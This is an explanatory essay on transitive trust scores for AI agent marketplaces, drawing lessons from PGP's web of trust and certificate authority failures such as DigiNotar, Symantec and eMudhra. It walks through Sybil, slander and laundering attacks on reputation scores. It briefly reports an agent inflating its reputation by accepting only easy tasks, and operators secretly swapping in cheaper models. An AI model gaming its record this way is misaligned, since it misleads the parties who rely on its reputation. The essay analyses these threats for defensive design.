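# Transitive trust scores among AI agents, and what webs of trust and reputation systems teach about them

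## What a transitive trust score is, and how it can be cheated

A transitive trust score is a number that estimates how far one party can rely on a stranger, based on ratings from the parties that connect them. If A has found B reliable in past dealings, and B has found C reliable in the same way, then A has some reason to rely on C, though less than B has. Designers of encryption software, file-sharing networks and review sites have used versions of the idea since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have proposed it for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks, and may hire or pay other agents, without a person approving each step.

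AI agents have to deal with strangers when they divide work among specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a financial report that no single agent could produce: one agent coordinates, another finds the market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses the trends. Inside a company, somebody chooses these agents in advance, but on an open market the coordinating agent has to choose among providers it has never used. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened such a market, where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 157 days of agent payments from 16 blockchains and counted 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, or about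 nine cents each, so investigating a seller costs more than the purchase.

The DeepMind paper says that reputation systems in such markets must be "sybil-resistant" and "manipulation-proof", but does not specify how to design the score. A Sybil is a fake or duplicate identity run by someone who also runs others. The paper also proposes other defences alongside the reputation system: a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits, and monitoring for collusion.

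Some purchases need no chain of trust. Xia and Wang (2026) point out in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that when a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests, a record of checked results has the same weight no matter who forwards it. Transitive trust matters when the evidence is instead subjective ratings, assessments nobody can verify, or reports from other organisations.

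### Graphs, scores and decay

*Direct trust* is one party's rating of another, based on its own dealings with that party. Together, these ratings form a *trust graph*, a network whose points are participants and whose weighted arrows show how much one trusts another. *Transitive trust* is an estimate of the missing ratings, inferred from the existing ones.

Most pairs in a trust network have no direct rating between them. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) studied the product-review site Epinions, where 130,000 people had given about 800,000 ratings of one another, roughly six each. The study hid some of the ratings, predicted them from the others, and found that a few ratings per person were enough to predict trust between any two people with high accuracy. This supports inferring trust through intermediaries. But the test measured agreement with ratings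 users had already given, and nobody was trying to defeat the prediction.

A *global score* is one score per participant, the same for every observer. *The Trust Fabric (2025)*, a proposal for AI agents, computes one with a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each agent's score combines the trust that flows to it through the graph with a base amount it gets regardless. The proposal says this makes the score more robust against Sybils, which are fake identities. But if every agent gets the same base amount, someone can create many fake identities and have each pass most of its base amount to the agent they want to promote. The alternative is to give the base amount only to *trust seeds*, participants trusted from the outset, but this requires someone to choose them.

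A *personalised score* starts from one observer's position in the graph, so it differs between observers. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this is closer to how trust works. Their example is a man who will never trust his mother-in-law as much as his wife does, however well he gets to know her. She treats the two of them differently, so no single score would be right for both. They grant that one aggregate score for everybody is usually easier to produce.

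Trust scores commonly shrink with each intermediary (*distance decay*) and as the evidence ages (*time decay*). *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration (2025)*, for instance, discounts old records so that an agent's recent behaviour counts for more. If a rating loses half its weight every 30 days, one from 90 days ago has an eighth of the weight of a new one.

### Four agents

Suppose A wants a contract translated, and D, which A has never dealt with, offers to do it. On a scale from 0 to 1, A trusts B at 0.9 and C at 0.6. B trusts D at 0.8, and C trusts D at 0.5.

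The simplest rule is to multiply the trust scores along the path. A's trust in D is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through B and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 through C. The product can never exceed the lowest score on the path, which fits the intuition that a recommendation should weaken as it is passed along. If we also apply a decay factor of 0.5 for each step beyond the first, both results are halved because each path has one extra step, so 0.72 becomes 0.36 and 0.30 becomes 0.15.

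A now has two numbers for D and must combine them into one. If it takes the maximum, D scores 0.36. Fake identities don't help D, because a hundred weak paths count no more than the best of them. An attacker does better to deceive, bribe or hack the best-placed intermediary, B. The attacker can then ignore C, because C's doubts have no effect under this rule.

If A takes the sum, D scores 0.51. Summing rewards corroboration, which is sensible when B and C formed their views separately. Guha and colleagues use a similar sum, with a discount on longer chains. But an attacker can manufacture corroboration. Suppose D's operator secretly runs another agent, S, and C trusts S at 0.5. That link, from an honest participant to one the attacker controls, is an *attack edge*. S trusts ten Sybils at 1, and each Sybil trusts D at 1. Every new path (A to C to S to a Sybil to D) is worth 0.30 before decay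 and 0.0375 after decay over the three extra steps. The attacker can make up for this decay by adding more paths. Ten add 0.375 to D's score, slightly more than B's honest recommendation, and a hundred add 3.75, on a scale that was supposed to stop at 1.

One repair is to give each participant a fixed amount of trust to divide among everyone it rates. S's ten Sybils then share the trust that one would have received, so D gains nothing from the extra nine. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, divides trust this way. There are theorems about how well any such rule can resist fake identities.

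If A takes the average, D scores about 0.26. Averaging keeps the score from growing without limit, but it lowers D's score merely because a second agent, one A trusts less, also recommended D. A rival can lower it much further. If S and the ten Sybils belong to a competitor of D's, and each Sybil rates D at zero, the average over twelve paths is 0.04. Weighting each opinion by A's trust in whoever holds it is fairer, and gives 0.68 for the two honest opinions before any decay on the last step. But each Sybil still carries a weight of 0.075, so a hundred of them rating D at zero lower the score from 0.68 to 0.11.

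All three rules also assume that the two paths are separate. If B has never used D and took its 0.8 from C, then A counts C's opinion twice. Jøsang's 2007 tutorial, *Trust and Reputation Systems*, therefore requires participants to pass on only first-hand experience. A can ask B to do this but can't easily check whether B complied.

### Good conduct and good judgement

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 assumes that both scores measure the same kind of thing, but they may not. B's score of 0.8 for D measures how well D translates. A's score of 0.9 for B should measure how well B can tell good translators from bad ones, but A may have based it on bookkeeping that B once did for A.

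A trust score can be about who someone is, how well they perform, or how reliably they judge others. A signature can prove that a message came from D without showing that D can translate. Jøsang calls trust in performance *functional trust* and trust in recommendations *referral trust*. In his example, a mother relies on a friend for childcare, and the friend relies on a certain mechanic for car repairs. This does not mean the mother should trust the mechanic with either job. Trust can pass along a chain only if the last link is functional trust, every earlier link is referral trust, and all the links concern the same matter.

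An agent that behaves well may still be a poor judge of others. DeFigueiredo and colleagues give the example of an honest friend whose opinion of other people's honesty is worth little because he is naive. They also distinguish good cooks from good food critics, so their formal model has one graph for who cooks well, another for who judges cooks well, another for who judges those judges well, and so on. These separate graphs are hard to maintain. In their working example they merge them into one, reasoning that a good cook can probably spot other good cooks, and Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to do the same for lack of data. That is a fair guess about cooks but a poor security assumption, because an attacker needs only one respected participant whose judgement is worse than its work.

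The difference between doing a task well and evaluating other agents well matters as soon as AI agents pass work down a chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers an agent A that hires B, which hires C for part of the job. A usually cannot watch C, so the paper suggests that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then has to assess B's ability to monitor C. The paper adds that an agent may be capable of a task without knowing enough to evaluate other agents, and that an outside verifier should then approve the handover. Records of completed tasks are the easiest evidence to gather about B, but they contain almost nothing about how well B evaluates other agents.

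There are different kinds of performance. In an example from *AgentReputation (2026)*, an agent's skill at debugging should not count as evidence that it can audit software for security holes.

### The attacks

Sybils have already appeared. Most of the other attacks work without them and work better with them.

*Collusion* is coordination between participants, real or fake, to raise or lower scores. Requiring proof that a transaction took place does not stop it, because colluders can make real trades with each other and so produce genuine records. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) notes that a system can look for groups whose members deal almost exclusively with each other, but that this search is computationally hard in general, so real systems rely on rules of thumb.

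*Slander* means giving false negative ratings, as the rival's Sybils do above. A system that ignores negative ratings is immune to slander, but honest participants then have no way to warn each other. If the system gives negative ratings significant weight, a small group can use false ones to ruin a competitor.

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It helps an agent whenever newcomers get a higher score than known offenders. Designers can discourage it by giving newcomers low scores, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

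An attacker can also *abuse a good record*, behaving well until the score is high and then cheating. Hoffman and colleagues explain that if a formula gives old and recent actions equal weight, the score falls slowly because the long good history outweighs the new offences. Time decay shortens that delay, but it also reduces the weight of old offences. A good record can also be easy to build. The delegation paper by Tomašev and colleagues describes an agent that inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

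*Reputation laundering* makes an untrustworthy party look trustworthy through endorsements, intermediaries, or a record that was bought or built to be abused. Transitive scores are most exposed to laundering through an intermediary. If A would refuse to deal with D but trusts B, D can persuade B to vouch for it or do the job as B's subcontractor. When D is a subcontractor, A may never learn that D was involved, because B can have ordinary commercial reasons for hiding its suppliers.

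An attacker can also launder trust from one skill to another. Xia and Wang studied systems that use results from related skills when they have few results for an agent in the relevant one. The estimate is an average in which each related result has a reduced weight β. If an attacker has *n* perfect results in an easy related skill and none in the skill that matters, its estimate is (β × *n* × 1) / (β × *n*) = 1. Because β and *n* cancel, lowering β doesn't help, and neither does limiting how fast the attacker can collect results, since one is enough. In their experiment, the average shortfall between the best available agent and the one the system chose rose from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. Refusing to fill gaps for agents with no direct evidence in the relevant skill limits the damage, though an attacker can pay to get around that rule.

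### Copies, and names that outlast their models

Everything so far would apply to people. Two things are peculiar to AI agents, at least in degree.

An agent is very easy to copy. Early in 2026, the security firm Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database showed 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited the rate of registration, so a simple loop could have added millions more. Fortune (2026) adds that the site had no check to distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. An owner may run several agents openly, so the ratio doesn't measure fraud, but it does show how easy it can be to create identities. Creating the hundred Sybils in the example above would have taken an afternoon at most. This is why Tomašev and colleagues, in the paper on distributed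 safety, want every agent's key bound to a verified legal owner, including the keys of agents that other agents create. Copying also weakens honest corroboration, because B and C may be instances of the same base model, and then they may make the same mistakes about D.

The model behind an agent's name can also change without notice. According to *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), many agent systems hold an agent's identity outside the model's weights, so the operator can replace the model and keep the name. Some sellers also appear to advertise one model and serve another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 access points at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of whether they were serving the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash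 scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence of a swap but not proof, and these were grey-market sellers, so the failure rate can't be assumed to hold for agents in general. The difficulty of spotting a swap does apply more widely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found substitution hard to detect for anyone who sees only a model's answers.

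Ratings attach to an agent's name, so an operator can earn a good record with an expensive model and then serve a cheap one under the same name. Rules against whitewashing will not catch this, because the operator has not dropped an identity. Time decay helps only once the cheap model's bad work has drawn enough bad ratings to outweigh the good ones the expensive model earned.

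## The PGP web of trust

In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program that became one of the first systems in which computer users accepted strangers on the word of intermediaries. PGP users needed to know whether an encryption key belonged to the person named on it, which is a narrower question than whether a stranger will do good work.

Each PGP user has two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which encrypts messages to its owner and checks the owner's signatures. Only the owner has the secret key, which decrypts those messages and makes those signatures. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other privately, provided each has the other's real public key. Zimmermann's manual, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, describes how a fake key defeats this. Someone downloads Alice's public key from an electronic bulletin board, but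 Charlie has broken into the board and replaced her key with his own under her name. Charlie can now read whatever the sender writes to Alice. He can then encrypt it again with Alice's real key and send it on, so that neither Alice nor the sender notices.

One answer is a certificate authority, a central body that vouches for everybody's keys. Zimmermann thought this suited companies and governments, but he didn't want to force users to accept an authority that somebody else had chosen. In 1992 he proposed that users vouch for each other instead. If David knows Alice and has a genuine copy of her key, he can *sign* it, which means using his own secret key to attach a statement that the key is hers. Anyone who already has David's key and trusts him to check keys properly can then accept Alice's. Zimmermann expected that people would collect signatures from many of these *introducers*, and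 that this would produce "a decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys".

A signature on a key is only as reliable as the check behind it. Zimmermann told users to sign a key only on first-hand knowledge, preferably after getting it from its owner. Many did this at key-signing parties, where people compared identity documents and then signed each other's keys. GnuPG, a free program that does the same job as PGP, lets signers record how careful they were. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration* gives the example of an extensive check in which the signer meets the owner, compares the key's fingerprint (a short code computed from the key), looks at a passport, and exchanges email to confirm the address. But by default a signature doesn't record how careful the signer was, so one made after an hour of checking can look the same as one made without any. GnuPG always accepts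 these default signatures.

### Valid keys and trusted introducers

PGP separates the validity of a key from trust in its owner as an introducer. A key is *valid* if there is enough evidence that it belongs to the person named on it. *Introducer trust*, which the software calls ownertrust, is how far the user relies on that person to check other people's keys. It is a form of what Jøsang calls referral trust, and Zimmermann wanted it to reflect competence as well as honesty. The program calculates validity, but the user has to set introducer trust. Neither measures the owner's general character. Zimmermann remarks that signing a sociopath's key doesn't risk the signer's credibility, as long as the key really belongs to the sociopath.

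Under GnuPG's classic rule, a key is valid if the user, one fully trusted introducer, or three marginally trusted introducers have signed it. The introducers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to the user's key can be at most five signatures long. Users can change all three numbers. By default, PGP in 1994 required signatures from only two marginally trusted introducers.

In *Documentation of trust model*, a message to a GnuPG mailing list, Goutte-Gattat (2017) describes a case that users often misunderstand. Alice has signed Bob's key and fully trusts Bob as an introducer. Bob has signed Carol's key, and Carol has signed David's. Carol's key is valid for Alice because one full introducer is enough, but David's is not, because Alice has never set any introducer trust for Carol. Bob may trust Carol completely, but he recorded that opinion on his own computer, which doesn't share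 it with Alice's.

David's key would still be valid if Erin, Frank and Grace had also signed it, and Alice had signed their keys and marked each owner as marginally trusted. Without Grace's signature, the key would be one signature short, and GnuPG would list it as only marginally valid.

Signatures alone do not pass trust on. When a user exports a key, PGP includes the signatures but leaves out how much the user trusts each signer as an introducer, which Zimmermann treated as a private opinion. He also doubted that such opinions should be passed on, since an honest friend can still be gullible. The classic web is therefore much less transitive than its name suggests. Alice can learn who owns a key through a chain of people, but she has to choose every introducer in the chain herself.

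This restriction is also Alice's main protection against Sybils. A hundred of them can sign David's key without affecting whether she accepts it, because she has not made any of them an introducer. An attacker has to fool people she has chosen, either one full introducer or three marginal ones.

GnuPG does not reduce a signature's weight with distance or age. It counts the fifth signature in a chain as much as the first, but ignores any after the fifth. An old signature keeps its full weight until it expires or the signer revokes it.

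OpenPGP, the standard that grew out of PGP, also has *trust signatures*, which do pass trust on. By putting a trust signature on Carol's key, Bob states that the key is hers and that he considers her a trustworthy introducer. If Alice has issued one for Bob, her software treats Carol as an introducer too, and David's key becomes valid even though Alice has never assessed Carol herself. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), a draft specification from the developers of Sequoia PGP, another OpenPGP program, describes how the signer can limit this trust. The settings cover the amount of trust, the number of further steps it may travel, and a text pattern that can restrict it, for instance to the addresses of one company.

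Without tight limits, trust signatures lose the protection of the classic rule. If Carol may appoint introducers, she can appoint any number of her own Sybils. John Douceur analysed this weakness of vouching schemes in 2002, and Raph Levien designed metrics to contain it. The PGP web did little to test how serious it is in practice. Lebbing (2017) wrote in *Documentation of trust model* that people used trust signatures only in very limited settings. PGP's history is therefore mostly evidence about vouching for names, and only weak evidence about trust that passes automatically from one person to another.

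### How far the web grew

Most early users never joined the web. *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* reports that in January 1996 only about a third of keys had a signature from any other key, and only a sixth had two or more. The usual measure of the web is its *strong set*, the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The same statistics put it at 2,047 keys in one count and 3,100 in a later one. Henk Penning found about 18,000 keys in early 2003 and about 62,000 at the beginning of 2018. By May 2019 the strong set had shrunk to about 57,500. It had grown steadily for fifteen years but remained small for a system that Zimmermann had meant to cover all public keys.

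Even these figures overstate how much of the web a user can rely on. A key belongs to the strong set if a chain of signatures exists, however long it is and whoever made them, but Alice can use the chain only if it is short enough and she has chosen every introducer along it. The size of the strong set is also easy to inflate. An isolated group whose members have all signed each other's keys joins as soon as one of them exchanges signatures with someone inside, so a thousand Sybils could enter through one careless person. They would gain nothing under GnuPG's classic rule, but they would look well connected to anyone who took membership as a sign of good standing.

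### Look-alike keys and junk signatures

The two best-known attacks on the web bypassed its trust rule. The first exploited the short identifiers, eight hexadecimal characters long, that people used for years to refer to keys. Only about 4.3 billion such identifiers exist, so an attacker can generate keys until one matches the target's. In 2014 a project called Evil32 did this for every key in the strong set and copied the signatures too, so that the fakes were signed by one another just as the originals were. GnuPG's rule would not have accepted the fakes, since no genuine introducer had signed them. But a person who looked up a short identifier and saw the right name, with familiar names among the signers, could easily have picked the wrong key. GnuPG's manual now suggests identifying a key by its full fingerprint, or at least by a 16-character identifier.

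The second attack hit the keyservers, the public directories from which users downloaded keys and the signatures on them. Hansen explains in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that the PGP community of the early 1990s expected repressive governments to force operators to replace people's keys, so the community built an international network of servers that compared their records and never deleted anything. Anyone could add signatures to anyone else's key, the OpenPGP standard set no limit on their number, and not even the key's owner could remove them.

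In late June 2019, unknown attackers added junk signatures to the keys of two prominent OpenPGP contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Hansen's key ended up with nearly 150,000 signatures, about as many as the keyservers could handle and far more than GnuPG could. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* reported about 55,000 on his own key, totaling 17 megabytes. With that key on the computer, checking one signed version of a program, which normally takes less than one second of processor time, took 145. *PSA*, a warning on a Tor Project mailing list, passed on reports that the attackers had also flooded at least two of the keys the project uses to sign its privacy software.

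The junk signatures did damage without making any false key valid, because GnuPG had to process them before it could disregard them. Hansen worried most about Linux systems, where checking downloaded software had become the main use of OpenPGP. If an attacker flooded a Linux vendor's key with signatures, administrators who refreshed their keys could no longer install updates. A public registry of agent ratings would have the same problem if anyone could add unlimited ratings, even if its formula gave strangers' ratings no weight.

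Experts had known about this weakness for more than a decade. The keyserver software began as a proof of concept for a doctoral thesis, and Hansen knew of nobody who felt qualified to overhaul it. The network was designed without a central authority, so every operator would have had to adopt any repair separately. Hansen concluded that the network could not be saved and told high-risk users to stop using it immediately.

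GnuPG responded with version 2.2.17, which by default ignores other people's signatures on any key that comes from a keyserver. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, does not distribute such signatures, and it publishes the name and address on a key only after the owner of the address agrees. Both changes counter flooding, but they also cut off the main way signatures had reached strangers. In a bug report for the operating system Arch Linux, Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that the new version left the whole web of trust "neutered". Arch, which relied on signatures from keyservers to recognise new packagers, reversed the change in its own copy of GnuPG the next day.

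GnuPG's manual still lists the 2019 restriction among its defaults. The current version of the standard, *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), still defines trust signatures. Specialists are still clarifying what third-party signatures mean. The IETF draft *OpenPGP Signatures and Signed Messages* (2025), for example, allows a signature that attaches a note to a name without vouching that the key belongs to that name. The draft's June 2026 version describes the rules for a signature that confirms another signature as "still not well-defined".

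People can still sign keys and share the signatures directly, or publish them in a maintained collection, but a stranger can no longer count on finding them in a public pool. When GnuPG needs a key for an email address, it now looks first on the user's computer and then at the domain in the address. The user therefore relies on whoever runs the domain and on the certificate authority that certifies its web server.

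### Why it stayed small

The simplest explanation is that the web was too much work. GnuPG's manual says that signing keys and choosing introducers is time-consuming, and that even security-conscious users rarely do it thoroughly, though its evidence for this is only anecdotal. Most people instead accept the first key they see for an address and become suspicious only if it changes. GnuPG has an experimental mode, *trust on first use*, that automates this habit. The manual says this mode is much less secure than the web of trust, because it shows only that a key has stayed the same, and the first key may have been Charlie's.

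Software agents could sign keys, renew them and apply the trust rule thousands of times a day without finding the work tedious. But much of the tedious work was checking who owned each key, and that checking gave a signature its value. An agent can easily make another prove that it controls a key by asking it to sign a random number. Finding out which person or company is behind the key is much harder, and an agent that signs without finding out adds another junk signature. Choosing introducers is also hard to automate. Alice's settings record her opinion of how careful Bob is. An agent would have to derive that opinion from a record of Bob's past signatures, and attackers would then have a reason to fake such records.

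The web of trust has worked much better in communities where somebody checks keys for everyone else. In Arch Linux, according to the ArchWiki, at least three of the project's master keys sign each packager's key. Each user's computer has its own key, which signs the master keys, and the user trusts them to vouch for the packagers. Runge (2022), in *Web of Trust for distribution keyrings*, adds that packagers cannot publish anything until they have three signatures. The master keys are trust seeds, and the three-signature requirement prevents a thief with one stolen master key from admitting an impostor. The Linux kernel's developers also maintain a collection of keys, and Sequoia PGP's *Pretty graphics for the Web of Trust* (2023) describes tools for mapping such webs.

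Debian, another Linux system, is made by volunteers around the world and has no employees. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, by Wolf and González Quiroga, explains that a central authority would not fit the project's flat organisation, but that the open web of trust was not sufficient by itself. Debian therefore adopted a "curated" web. Every user who installs software from these projects relies on their signatures, so the small webs protect many people who have never signed a key. They are good evidence that tedium was a large part of the problem. They also had to give up some of Zimmermann's original aim, because the project chooses the introducers and the user mostly accepts them.

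A second explanation is that the signatures certify only identity. This is a weak explanation of why PGP stayed small, since identity was what its users wanted to know, but it matters more for a similar web of agents. Even if every agent's key had a correct signature, A would learn only that an offer really came from D, not whether D does good work, and faster signing would not change that. Correct identities would still be useful, because a cheated buyer would know whom to pursue, and an operator with a bad record would find it harder to come back under another name.

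In Arch Linux, a signature does indicate something about conduct, because it identifies someone the project allows to publish software. That information comes from the people who decided to admit the packager. Software can easily pass their decision on to millions of computers, but it cannot improve the decision.

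## Certificate authorities and their failures

Zimmermann wanted PGP's users to choose their own introducers, but on the web, browser and operating system makers choose them for everyone. These introducers are certificate authorities, which check who controls a website and then sign a *certificate*, a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular site name. Their record is the best available evidence about trust that passes automatically through intermediaries on a very large scale.

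### How a browser trusts a website

Every browser relies on a list of *root certificates*, which contain the public keys of the authorities it trusts from the outset. These authorities are the web's trust seeds. An authority normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign certificates for a few *intermediate* authorities, which sign the certificates of ordinary websites.

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends its own certificate and an intermediate authority's certificate. The browser checks that the intermediate's key signed the site's certificate, that a root key signed the intermediate's certificate, and that the root is on its list of trusted roots. It also checks that the site's certificate names the right site and has not expired, and it makes the site prove that it holds the matching secret key. If every check passes, the browser opens an encrypted connection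 without alerting the user.

This is transitive trust without decay. In terms of the earlier four-agent example, every link has a score of 1, so the product along the chain is always 1. The browser needs only one valid chain, which amounts to taking the maximum over all paths. An attacker therefore has to corrupt only one intermediary, and can pick the one with the worst security because the browser trusts them all equally.

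By default, any authority on a browser's list can vouch for any site. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, browsers will also accept a certificate in the bank's name from any other authority on their lists.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that none fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. Over ten years it is 63%. If just one of the 100 is careless and has a 10% chance of failing, the yearly figure rises to 18.5%, even though the average failure rate per authority is only about 0.2%. Real failures are not fully independent, because authorities use similar software and attackers reuse their methods, but trusting a long list of authorities is still much riskier than trusting any one of them.

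### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites and the Dutch government, and browsers worldwide accepted them. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over its systems. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. The machines that signed certificates were on a separate part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other hacked computers. The intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, covering 53 names, and warned that the list was incomplete. One was valid for every address under google.com, including Gmail. According to SC Magazine, Fox-IT also found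 unpatched software, servers without anti-virus protection, and passwords that were easy to guess.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when its staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the office records. It revoked those it could find but missed the Google certificate, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident.

In August, attackers used that certificate to place themselves between Google and a large number of people in Iran. Fox-IT could estimate how many because browsers often check with an authority's server that a certificate is still valid. Checks on the false Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is a rough count of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never check. The attackers could probably read these people's traffic and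 may have collected their passwords.

The attack came to light on 28 August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was blocking Gmail. In addition to the normal chain of signatures, Chrome had a separate check for Google's own certificates. The chain was valid, so a browser without that check would have accepted it.

DigiNotar could not revoke every false certificate because nobody could list them all. The intruder controlled the servers that held its logs and had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The Dutch tax administration was still not ready to give up its DigiNotar certificates, and it continued to use some after November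 with additional precautions.

Neither the people in Iran nor Google had chosen DigiNotar. A reputation score would not have helped them much, because the public had no reason to rate DigiNotar badly until the end of August, and the attackers needed only a few weeks.

### Symantec

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because relatively few sites depended on it. Symantec was one of the world's largest authorities and owned the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands. If browsers had dropped it overnight, a large part of the web would have stopped working for people who had done nothing wrong.

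Google caught Symantec issuing improper certificates in 2015. In January 2017, it emerged that Symantec had issued several more for domains whose owners had not asked for them (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). The investigation began with 127 certificates, and *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Google's count eventually reached 30,000. Symantec "strongly" objected to Google's response (CircleID, 2017).

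Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives a more serious reason for the distrust than the number of improperly issued certificates. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was deficient. Browsers had trusted Symantec's judgement about whom to delegate to, but could not see how it used that judgement.

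Google first proposed limiting the validity of new Symantec certificates to nine months and phasing out the old ones. After months of public debate, it settled on a longer plan in which Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 from about April 2018, and everything else from Symantec's old systems from about October 2018. Site owners could get replacements from any other trusted authority. Symantec meanwhile decided to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. In April 2018, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) still warned owners that their sites would break if they did not replace their certificates.

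For another 21 months, Chrome's users still relied, though decreasingly, on an authority that Google no longer considered trustworthy. An authority with many customers can do more damage when it fails and is harder to remove. The same would be true of a widely used agent that vouches for others.

### Certificate Transparency

Google had no routine way to learn that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name. *Certificate Transparency* gives site owners a way to find such certificates by making authorities publish what they sign. After another set of false certificates, Entrust (2014), itself an authority, explained that domain owners need this because prevention sometimes fails.

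1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary copy to several public *logs*, run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is a promise to add the certificate to its public record within a fixed time.
3. The authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has timestamps from enough logs that the browser recognises.
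5. *Monitors*, which are programs that read the logs, alert a site's owner when a certificate for its name appears.

A log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The log computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry. It then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one code is left, which it signs. Changing any entry would change this top code. To prove that a log of four entries contains the third, the operator supplies the code of the fourth entry and the combined code of the first two. Anyone can then use these and the third entry to recompute the top code and compare it with the signed one. Each level halves the number of codes, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 codes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's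 entries unchanged.

The log accepts a certificate without checking whether the site's owner requested it, so Certificate Transparency detects bad certificates but does not prevent them. Someone who hacks an authority can still get a certificate into the logs and use it until a monitor notices it and browsers block it. Under this system, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to either log the Google certificate, exposing it to anyone watching for Google's name, or leave it out of the logs, making it useless in a browser that requires timestamps.

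Detection also depends on someone paying attention. In September 2025 someone noticed that Fina, which Unmitigated Risk (2025) calls an obscure authority, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1. The internet company Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up website addresses for users. An attacker with such a certificate who could also divert traffic might have impersonated the service. Fina had issued twelve in all. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but admitted it should have caught them earlier through Certificate Transparency, which it had helped to build.

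### A secret key of 4

The most serious recent failure involved eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. On 17 October 2026, a researcher told the browser makers that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities.

*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains why this was so easy. The secret key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication follows special rules. Computing the public key from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from the public key is impractical if *d* is chosen at random from about 10¹¹⁵ possible values. All eight of eMudhra's secret keys were below 256, and one was 4. Helme computed 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the results matched the public keys in the published certificates, and recovered all eight secret keys in less than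 a second. Anyone with these keys could have issued certificates for any website.

*eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports the company's explanation that an error during a key-generation ceremony in April 2025 produced a second, weak set of keys, which was published instead of the intended set. eMudhra said that the eight intermediates had never issued a certificate to a website. India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, but nobody can rule it out, because using the keys did not require breaking into anything.

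iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that the certificates had been public for about 18 months. They passed every routine check because a public key made from the number 4 has the same format as any other. One possible warning came in June 2025, when six of the company's lists of revoked certificates were found to be signed with the wrong secret key, according to Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025). That error would fit with the company having published the wrong set of keys, though the connection is only a guess. Mozilla closed the case as fixed.

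Sectigo, another authority, had also signed the eight intermediates, so software that removed eMudhra from its root list could still accept their certificates through Sectigo. Chrome and Firefox therefore blocked the eight keys directly, within hours of the report. Chrome's users were probably safe even before that, because Chrome requires timestamps from the logs, and the logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates.

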